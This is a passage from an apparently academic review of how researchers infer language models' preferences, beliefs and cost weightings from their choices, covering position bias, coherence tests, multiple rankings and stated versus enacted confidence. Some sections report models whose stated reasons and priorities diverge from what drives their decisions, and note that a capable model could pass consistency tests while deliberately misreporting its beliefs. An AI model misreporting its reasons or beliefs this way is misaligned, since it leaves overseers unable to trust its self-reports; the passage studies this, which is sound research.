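Suppose the push and the preference add up on the scale of *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B". Suppose also that the preference for the kayak is 1 and the push towards "A" is 2. When the kayak is option A, the log-odds of "A" are 2 + 1 = 3, and the model picks the kayak 95 per cent of the time. When the kayak is option B, they are 2 − 1 = 1, so the model answers "A" 73 per cent of the time and picks the kayak 27 per cent. The average is 61 per cent. Without the push, the model would pick the kayak 73 per cent of the time in either order. With a push of 6, the average would be 50.3 per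 cent, which is too close to a tie to detect from 20 answers.

On these assumptions, averaging never puts the wrong option ahead, but it shrinks small preferences much more than large ones. A model with a strong position bias could therefore look more even-handed between the citizens of two countries than it would without the bias.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster avoid the shrinkage by combining log-odds instead of choices. They take the log-odds of "A" in each order and halve the difference. In the kayak example this gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, exactly the preference. The correction works only if the push is the same in both orders, and it needs either the model's probabilities or enough samples to estimate them.

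### Wording and format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, went beyond the small change of swapping two options to test whether models have stable cultural values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They reversed the order of the answers in some versions and varied whether the models replied with a number or in words.

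Neither change affects what the question means. To judge the size of the shifts, the researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the variation between 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often had a larger effect. Reversing the answer scale could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble most.

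In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged the results. For letters that contrasted a long-term with a short-term outlook, it made little difference whether the models compared two letters or rated each one separately (an effect of 0.053), but making them explain themselves before giving a rating had an effect of 0.770 on the same measure. On three of the six cultural dimensions, the ratings also shifted significantly depending on whether the prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

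Khan and colleagues treat all of these as changes that shouldn't matter. That is clearly right for the reversed scale, but less clearly right for the explanations. A person who changes her mind after thinking about her reasons isn't being incoherent. An applicant may also reasonably look for different things in a letter than a manager does.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran checks, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions inside long software bug reports. GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across all these versions, as did those of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

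The two sets of results are compatible, because a shift that affects every outcome equally doesn't change a correlation. If a new format moved every answer 0.2 towards "agree", the old and new answers would correlate perfectly, even though the average would have moved by more than the usual difference between countries. A forced choice between two outcomes is also less affected by this kind of shift, since a bias towards one end of a scale favours neither outcome once the experimenter has asked in both orders.

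Even when the correlation is high, the order of neighbouring outcomes can vary a lot. On a list that runs from an asteroid impact to a fall in global poverty, a dozen outcomes near the middle could change places without much effect on the correlation. The exchange rates between nationalities depend on similarly small differences, and Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's unequal treatment of countries disappeared when they let it answer "No preference".

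### Better and worse versions of one outcome

*Incoherent Values?* kept the format fixed and varied the outcomes by degrees. If a model would rather have a decent generator than a week's holiday, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the holiday. Fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes can't test this, because each outcome gets its own number and the list may contain only one generator.

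The researchers took outcomes from the list used in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. This gave them 146 "ladders" of seven steps. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each step was better than the one below, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed. They had the model being tested choose between every step and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and recorded how often it picked the step.

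Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven numbers. A curve that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 passes the main test as long as it never falls. A drop from 0.50 at the fourth step to 0.48 at the fifth would make it fail, because the model would have picked a better outcome slightly less often than a worse one.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of curves passed. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could tell which generator was better, but their choices between generators and holidays didn't always reflect this.

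The test is strict, because a single small dip is enough to fail a curve. The best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, so most dips were slight or local. But random sampling is unlikely to explain them, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, and the models mostly chose the same way on every repetition.

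A bigger problem with using the pass rate to rank models appears when we compare it with the share of curves that had a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
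| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

("With reasoning" means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers.) Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate of the 16 configurations and the lowest share of upward trends. A flat curve passes because it never falls. For example, if a model would always rather save a life than own any generator, its curve for that pair is zero at all seven steps. That preference is coherent, but the pair hardly tests whether the model's values respond to quality. GPT-5.4 Nano responded to far more of the ladders, so it had more chances to fail.

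The results also cast doubt on the finding that coherence grows with general ability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 per cent. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, including a 33-point gain for Nano, but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The effect of size is hard to interpret because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

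*Incoherent Values?* suggests that models are least coherent where their training texts disagree. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. But these categories contained four, one and three ladders respectively, so a few badly written steps could explain the difference.

### One ranking or several

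Cycles can also arise when a model draws on several rankings, none of which contains a cycle. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of these:

- kayak, mug, pencil;
- mug, pencil, kayak;
- pencil, kayak, mug.

The model will pick the kayak over the mug, the mug over the pencil, and the pencil over the kayak, each two times in three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in voting in 1785. An experimenter who fitted a single ranking to these choices would have to rank the three objects equally and conclude that the model was indifferent, although every answer came from a definite preference.

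Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models chose between pairs from four sets of 50 items: which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

They first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If so, and if the noise is alike for every item, the choices obey *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, a model that picks x over y 70 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time should pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete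 rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues count the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* among those that their test excludes. This goes too far, because that model gives each outcome its own variance and so can break the strong rule while keeping a single ranking. Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1.2 and the mug 0.4, both with a variance of 0.08, while a mystery prize has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.68. The kayak should then beat the mug 98 per cent of the time but the prize only 69 per cent of the time, although the prize ranks below the mug. The model still can't produce the cycle of athlete, executive and old woman, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, whatever the variances.

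The researchers then fitted a model with up to five rankings, each with its own share of the answers and its own probability of a random choice. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as one. The gains were largest on the driverless-car dilemmas and the half-lives, and there was little or no gain on jokes and cities.

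They fitted the same model to people's answers to the driverless-car dilemmas. One ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 per cent of the human choices. Another, which protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, accounted for 26 per cent. Gemma 4 31B's answers matched only the first ranking.

The fit also found a single ranking behind Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas, yet those answers broke the strong rule more than noise would. Something besides a mixture of rankings must be causing violations, at least in this model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that their only evidence for the separate rankings is the choices themselves. The case against one ranking with uniform noise is much stronger than the case for any particular set of rankings.

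### Tests on the probabilities of single answers

Buchanan and Foster tested coherence on a narrower subject, where they could control every feature of the options. Each prompt described two investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and the model had to reply "A" or "B". For seven open-weight models, they read the *logits*, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. For five closed models, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

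If u(A) and u(B) are the two logits, then:

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(u(A) − u(B)) / τ]

Here τ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's answers more varied when raised. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to a random utility model, in which the logits are the utilities and the temperature sets the amount of noise. The proof is correct, but it applies to every question a language model can answer in one word, such as "What is the capital of France?" The equivalence alone can't show that the logits measure preferences. Showing that also requires the logits to behave like utilities across questions, so the researchers scored 12 models on six conditions from economic theory, with 1 as a perfect score.

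| Condition | What a perfect model does | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gives all its probability to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Forms no cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
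| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect scores for monotonicity are less impressive than they look, because one portfolio in each comparison was better on both risk and return. Models rarely go wrong when one option is plainly better, as their 97.3 per cent accuracy within ladders also shows. The transitivity scores are more informative, because those comparisons could involve a trade-off between risk and return. The researchers corrected for position before calculating either score, so neither describes the models' raw answers.

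The reflexivity scores are for a single order, and they are very low. Given the same portfolio twice, GPT-4o scored 0.009, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one label. This supports the claim that models pick a fixed letter when the options do not differ. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They say it appears only when the portfolios are identical, though elsewhere they say it also appears when they are nearly identical. The choice between $3,000 and a car shows that position can also decide between very different options.

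The failures of independence are more troubling for anyone who wants to measure how much a model prefers one thing to another. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds between two portfolios after a clearly worse one is added, and GPT-4o's 0.301 to more than a fivefold change. The order of the first two portfolios usually stayed the same. Thurstonian fits use only pairs, so a third option can't affect them directly. But they treat the odds between two outcomes as a measure of how far apart the model values them, and adding a bad third option shouldn't change that distance.

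Training can reduce these weaknesses. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, with extra penalties for favouring a position, its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. A developer could evidently train a model to pass such tests, and its better scores would then reflect that training.

### Why a transitive ranking need not be a desire

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of two countries has more people. A well-informed model will pick India over Nigeria, Nigeria over France, and India over France. Its answers will contain no cycles, and a Thurstonian fit will give each country a "utility" that predicts held-out choices very well. Close pairs such as France and Britain will produce divided answers, as close preferences do. The model could even pass the test with lotteries if the experimenter asks for the expected population of a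 country drawn at random from two, since the correct answer is the average of the two populations. These results would not show that the model wants countries to be populous.

Real data from Chawla and colleagues illustrate the same point. Qwen 3.6 35B's answers were far more coherent on a factual question about city populations than on value questions about driverless-car dilemmas. Its violations of strong transitivity exceeded the level expected from noise by 0.0002 on the populations and by 0.0859 on the dilemmas.

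Transitivity shows that a model's answers follow some quantity that stays much the same from one question to the next, but not what that quantity is. In the population experiment, we know it is population because the question names it and we can look up the answers. When the question is which outcome the model would prefer, only the word "prefer" indicates what the quantity is. If the model answers according to what most people would say, its ranking is as factual as the one by population.

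Inconsistent answers are equally weak evidence that a model has no desires. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B broke the strong rule in 13.8 per cent of the sets of three cities that included Denver, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but it came third in two of the model's fitted rankings and forty-first in the main one. Cities have definite populations, so the inconsistency came from the model's beliefs about Denver. Someone with stable desires could rank outcomes just as inconsistently if their beliefs about what one outcome involved kept changing.

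### Which findings depend on the procedure

A model's broad ranking of outcomes depends little on how researchers ask the question. If GPT-4o ranks a fall in poverty far above a job as a fry cook, it will probably do the same when the question is in Korean, when the options are reversed, and when they are labelled "Red" and "Blue". Claims that rely only on this broad ranking, such as the claim that capable models prefer most good outcomes to most bad ones, are well supported.

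Claims about outcomes that the model ranks close together are much less secure. Whether GPT-4o is indifferent between two such outcomes or slightly prefers one depends on how the experimenter interprets answers that follow an option's letter rather than its content. The size of the preference depends on whether the experimenter averages choices or log-odds, and on whether the answers come from one ranking or several. Calculating exchange rates between lives requires both the order of the outcomes and the distances between them, so all of these problems affect those rates too.

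Whether more capable models are more coherent depends on the measure. More capable models clearly have more accurate fitted utilities and a lower rate of cycles, but the ladder test shows no such trend among newer models.

The 92 per cent figure also describes averaged answers, whereas a user asks once, in one order. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o will pick whichever the user put first.

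## Inferring a model's beliefs and the costs it acts on together

Even if every format produced the same ranking of outcomes, the ranking would not show what a model believes. A model may rank a piece of news low because it already believes the news, as with the cure for cancer. Two methods published in 2026 account for belief. Like Ramsey with his coin, each fixes one unknown to solve for the other. In the first, researchers tell the model how bad each kind of mistake is and infer how likely it thinks an event is. In the second, researchers ask the model how likely the event is and infer how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake.

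### Thresholds and costs

Suppose a model must decide whether to send a patient for a kidney test. Sending a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost F, and failing to send an ill patient is a missed case, with cost M. Correct decisions have no cost. If the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill is *p*, testing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, and skipping the test has an expected cost of *p* × M. Testing is the better choice when *p* is greater than F / (F + M).

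Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a model sends every patient whose probability of illness is above 1/3 and no one else, it treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, because 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. If the threshold is 0.2 instead, the ratio is 4.

To infer that ratio, we need to know the model's degrees of belief. Suppose we know only the probabilities it states, and its real degree of belief is always half of what it states. A model that switches at a stated 0.2 then really switches at 0.1, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If its real degree of belief matched what it states, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Its words and decisions are the same in both cases. As with the two readings of Karla, a change in the beliefs we attribute makes up for a change in the desires we attribute.

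The same problem arises if we fix the costs. Suppose we tell the model that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and it switches when its stated probability reaches 0.4 rather than 0.2. The probability it actually believes may be half the one it states, or it may believe what it states but disregard our instruction and treat a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

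Smolin and Wilder state the costs and solve for belief. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a short profile of a patient, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** The model reads part of a transcript of this party game, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one.
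- **Social science.** The model reads about an experiment and judges whether the first of two conditions produced a higher average result than the second.

The researchers asked 16 questions about every case. Three of them ask how likely the event is: as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve state the stakes, at four levels and in three wordings. At the 20 per cent level, the kidney prompts tell the model one of the following:

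- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent;
- a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm;
- a bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that maximises expected value should switch at the same probability in all three. Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one hidden degree of belief about each case, *z*, and that the probability of a "yes" decision (*a* = 1) depends on it like this:

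logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. Each question has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −α/β, which gives the threshold. The size of β shows how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and *z* is 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2). The odds of the event are then twice the threshold odds. If β is 2, the odds of a "yes" are 2², or 4 to 1, so the model outputs "yes" 80 per cent of the time. If β is 5, the odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and it outputs "yes" 97 per cent of the time.

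Without further restrictions, the hidden number would explain nothing, because a number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes a "yes" less likely. They also assume that once *z* is known, one answer doesn't help predict another. Finally, they tie the hidden scale to the model's stated probabilities by assuming that the probabilities it states for a case average to *z*.

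They estimated the constants from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the other answers. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the chance that the prediction was higher for a patient the model screened than for one it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

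For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate in situations that the fit had not covered. Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants to two of the three wordings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with the three domains. The fit must therefore have captured more than a habit of answering questions about bets or kidneys in a certain way. For these models, the answer to the one question asking for a numerical probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

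This success may be partly because the prompts ask the model to reason in writing before it answers. A strong model can write down an estimate each time and compare it with the stated threshold, and its answers will agree as long as its estimates stay similar. An interpretationist would accept that, since using the same estimate for different decisions is much of what having a belief involves. But most of these questions come close to telling the model to follow this procedure, and it may not do so when nobody mentions probabilities or costs.

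Weaker models often switched at different points depending on the wording. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another wording. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, in which case the difference comes from the model's preferences and its belief stays the same.

These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points were closest to the instructed ones. This counts against Terra's degree of belief being only half the probability it states. If it were, and Terra accepted the stakes, Terra would have switched at about twice the instructed probabilities.

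### Inferring the costs from the decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models about patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, children with fevers, and infants who were crying. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. These are scenario choices, since no patient's care depended on the answer.

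Deferring adds a third cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the condition, diagnosing has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and ruling the condition out has an expected cost of 4*p*. Expected cost is lowest if the model rules the condition out when *p* is below 0.125, diagnoses it when *p* is above 0.5, and defers in between. To infer the costs from the language model's decisions, the researchers use a random utility model, in which actions with lower expected costs are more probable, and find the costs that make those decisions most likely.

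They also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often the model's decisions matched the best action under each set of costs, given the probabilities it had stated.

| Model | Inferred costs | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
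| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The models often exaggerated. They gave missed cases more weight, relative to false alarms, when they described their priorities than when they made decisions.

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. Even so, in three of the four medical domains, the costs Llama stated for the case matched its decisions better than the inferred costs did. Some of the high scores are also less informative than they look, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and any set of costs that assigns a low enough cost to deferring will predict that.

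The inferred costs depend on the stated probabilities being accurate. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the probabilities and estimating the costs again. Errors averaging about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5 per cent. But random errors largely cancel out over many patients, unlike a constant distortion. If a model's real degrees of belief were all half of what it stated, these checks would give the same results, and the estimated ratio would still be 4 when the true ratio was 9.

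The researchers then tried to change one unknown at a time, starting with the costs. They gave the models a set of costs to use and predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted them and kept its beliefs. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. Most models moved towards the new costs, but some stopped short, some went too far and a minority moved the wrong way. When the researchers replaced the instructed costs with costs inferred from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. This higher correlation partly reflects fitting the costs to those decisions, but it suggests that much of the error came from models adopting the instructed costs imperfectly.

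Next, the team gave the models accurate probabilities. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, putting the new probabilities into the old decision rule should have predicted the improvement. Instead, the predictions correlated with the real changes at −0.26. The correlation reached 0.75 only when the team also let the inferred costs change. On their analysis, a model that sees a probability in the prompt acts as if the cost of deferring had risen.

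### Testing the stated probabilities

In an earlier paper from the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether the probabilities a model states could be the ones it acts on. They use the same medical domains and models, and their tests assume nothing about how bad a missed case or a false alarm is.

For the first test, suppose that a model states a 0.2 probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 15 of those 50 turn out to be ill, but only 5 of the other 50, the model must have used information about the illness in its decisions that it left out of its stated probabilities. If those probabilities had reflected all the information it used, the two groups would have had about the same rate of illness.

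The second test checks whether decisions move in the right direction. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill, though it doesn't need to switch at a sharp threshold.

All 16 combinations of model and domain failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probabilities alone, then added the model's decisions and measured how much the prediction error fell. It fell by an average of 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, and in several combinations they could not distinguish the improvement from zero. The strongest models' stated probabilities therefore left out fairly little of the information about illness contained in their decisions. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction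 throughout, six were consistent with doing so, and one, Llama on fever, moved in the wrong direction somewhere.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some nearly rational agent could sincerely hold the stated beliefs and behave exactly as the model does. The proof leaves the agent's costs open, so it can't settle whether the cost ratio is 4 or 9. For example, a model whose real degree of belief was always half the number it stated would pass both tests, because each stated number would still correspond to one real degree of belief, and higher numbers to higher degrees. The agent in the proof would have a ratio of 4, while the model's was 9. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the stated beliefs than to proving them, and that a capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

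Instructed costs can separate the two cases, as they did for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only if the model adopts them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* found that models often adopt them only in part. The first method therefore relies on models accepting the costs they are told, and the second relies on models reporting their beliefs accurately. Each method provides some evidence against the other's assumption.

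### Bets and penalties

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between stated confidence and conduct. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's probability and had it bet up to $100 of imaginary money. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 should bet on it when the market's probability is 0.6. No model bet on the right side more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

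The models may have revised their estimates after seeing the market's, but that alone wouldn't explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that started at 0.8 should bet against the event only if its estimate falls below the market's 0.6, and treating the market's estimate as evidence shouldn't lower the model's own below 0.6.

It is more plausible that the models misunderstood the bet. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the market's probability is 0.9, the right bet is against the event, even though it will probably happen. A model that thought its task was to pick the more likely outcome would bet the wrong way. Pal and colleagues first tested the models with bets on a fair coin, and six of the seven chose the right side. But this test couldn't reveal the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The directions of the models' bets also correlated at around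 0.9 between two versions of the task, as we would expect if the models were following a rule of their own.

Pal and colleagues also tested enacted choices. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, with the instruction to search only if unsure. Models generally searched more when their stated confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some models. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to defend the answers they were more confident in, but this relationship was also only moderate.

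How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy hardly predicted how consistently it acted on that confidence (the average correlation was 0.17). The method of measuring confidence made more difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, consistency averaged 0.61 when the researchers estimated confidence from repeated answers and 0.36 when they asked the model to state it. Pal and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency probably comes partly from the measurements and partly from the models, which may have no fixed confidence to measure.

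Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models hard exam questions that they could answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent sure (10/11), and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99 per cent sure.

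The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions agreed with their stated confidence from 12 per cent of the time (DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning) to 62 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Telling the models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. But when Wang and colleagues used the stated confidence to apply the rule for the models, every model's score improved.

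Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure to turn uncertainty into decisions. Someone inferring costs from the same behaviour would instead conclude that a model that answers when it is only 50 per cent sure is acting as if a wrong answer loses no more than a right one gains. The penalty existed only in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to attempt every question. If so, the models may have used their beliefs well but given the penalty no weight.

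Not every study of this kind finds the same indifference. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but that the estimates were too optimistic. A poor decision of that kind comes from a false belief. The studies' results may also differ partly because they tested different models. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models acted much less consistently, and the strongest models they tested are newer than any in the experiments on bets and penalties.

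### Stated reasons

Models can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the feature that mattered most. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it, and the goal was the best outcome for patients over five years. Neither option was ever better on every feature.

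Freedman and Toni used a model's earlier choices to fit a weight to each feature. The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices on new problems. But the feature the model named contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0 per cent of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because if safety and efficacy contributed almost equally to a choice, naming either is reasonable. In the quarter of cases where the contributions were closest, the model named a feature other than the one that best explained its choice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter where one feature led most clearly.

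Freedman and Toni tested which feature made the difference in 314 cases where the feature identified from the weights differed from the one the model named. They removed one feature from the descriptions. Removing the feature identified from the weights changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the feature the model had named. This is good evidence that the weights often describe the choice better than the model does.

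It is less clear what the weights measure. Because the prompt sets the goal, a high weight on safety may mean the model believes safe drugs lead to better outcomes over five years, not that it values safety for its own sake. Freedman and Toni interpret the results as evidence of only a weak kind of belief, meaning local priorities that the model can partly describe.

### Training a model to act on what it states

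*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tries to close the gap by training. The study used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and cases from 20 public datasets. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses. Offering support to a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. The model should therefore offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9 per cent.

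The researchers first asked each model for a probability without mentioning any decision. They then presented the decision and asked for a probability and an action together. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Once the prompt included the costs of mistakes, the probabilities also changed by more than random sampling would explain. Those costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out, so this looks like a desire affecting a belief.

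Each training example's target answer combined the model's initial probability with the action that followed from it. The researchers never used the true outcomes, so the training could make a model more coherent without making its beliefs more accurate.

Training the models to answer directly greatly reduced both faults. After this training, new ways of presenting the costs hardly changed the models' probabilities. On subjects not seen in training, the costs shifted the probabilities two to three times as much as on familiar ones, though still less than before training. The models chose actions about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but worse when the costs were presented in new ways. When the researchers left a whole type of presentation out of training, such as bets and trades, the models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions. Training them to write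 out the calculation instead led to fewer contradictions overall, but on new types of presentation, three of the six models then did worse than they had by reasoning step by step before training. The models had evidently learned part of the decision rule and part of the format.

The researchers also trained models to notice when a prompt left out one of the costs. Models that answered directly identified what, if anything, was missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases before training and in at least 85 per cent afterwards. This is useful because without both costs there is no threshold, so the model's belief doesn't determine an action.

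Such training changes the evidence available to an interpreter, though. It changes a model's actions to fit its words, when a developer could equally have changed the words to fit the actions. The model is easier to interpret once its words and actions agree, but their agreement doesn't show which was the better guide to its beliefs before training.

### What the designs take for granted about meaning

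All of these experiments add belief to the analysis and leave meaning fixed. The researchers assume that a model understands "probability", "false negative" and "chronic kidney disease" as they do.

Smolin and Wilder's comparison of wordings can detect some misunderstandings. If a model misread the word "bet", its decisions about bets would follow a different threshold from its other decisions, though this might look like aversion to risk. A misunderstanding that affects every question is much harder to find. One model might take "has chronic kidney disease" to mean that a doctor has diagnosed it, while another includes early disease that nobody has noticed. Either could use its reading consistently in all 16 answers. A single hidden number would fit each model's answers very well, but the two numbers would measure degrees of belief in different things.

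The inferred cost of deferring may depend on a misunderstanding of this kind. Yamin and colleagues ask the models, "Can you make a decision" about whether the patient is likely to have the condition, and count "No" as deferring, though they never ask whether the models want to defer. A model could take this as a question about whether the evidence is good enough, and its answer would then express a belief about the evidence. That would also explain why the inferred cost of deferring rose when the prompt supplied a probability. The estimate gave the model a better reason to say that it could decide, even if it cared about mistakes as much as before.

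Davidson's interpreter would work out what a sentence means from the events that change the speaker's confidence in it, as in the coffee example. Smolin and Wilder have some of the evidence this requires, because their data record which patients really had kidney disease. They could check whether a model's stated probabilities follow that record more closely than they follow a record of earlier diagnoses.

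## What models say they value and what they choose

Smolin and Wilder compared a model's estimate of the probability that a patient had kidney disease with its decision about the same patient. Researchers who compare stated values with choices usually ask questions that match less closely. They ask the model about a general principle, such as whether one may sacrifice one life to save five, and then about a particular case. If the two answers differ, the model may not be following its principle, or the principle may not determine what to choose in that case.

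### Principles and cases

Peter's choice between Veronica and Flora comes from a set of 23 general questions that Gu and colleagues wrote about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other topics. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question in ten paraphrases and recorded how often each model endorsed a principle, then how often it followed that principle in several described cases.

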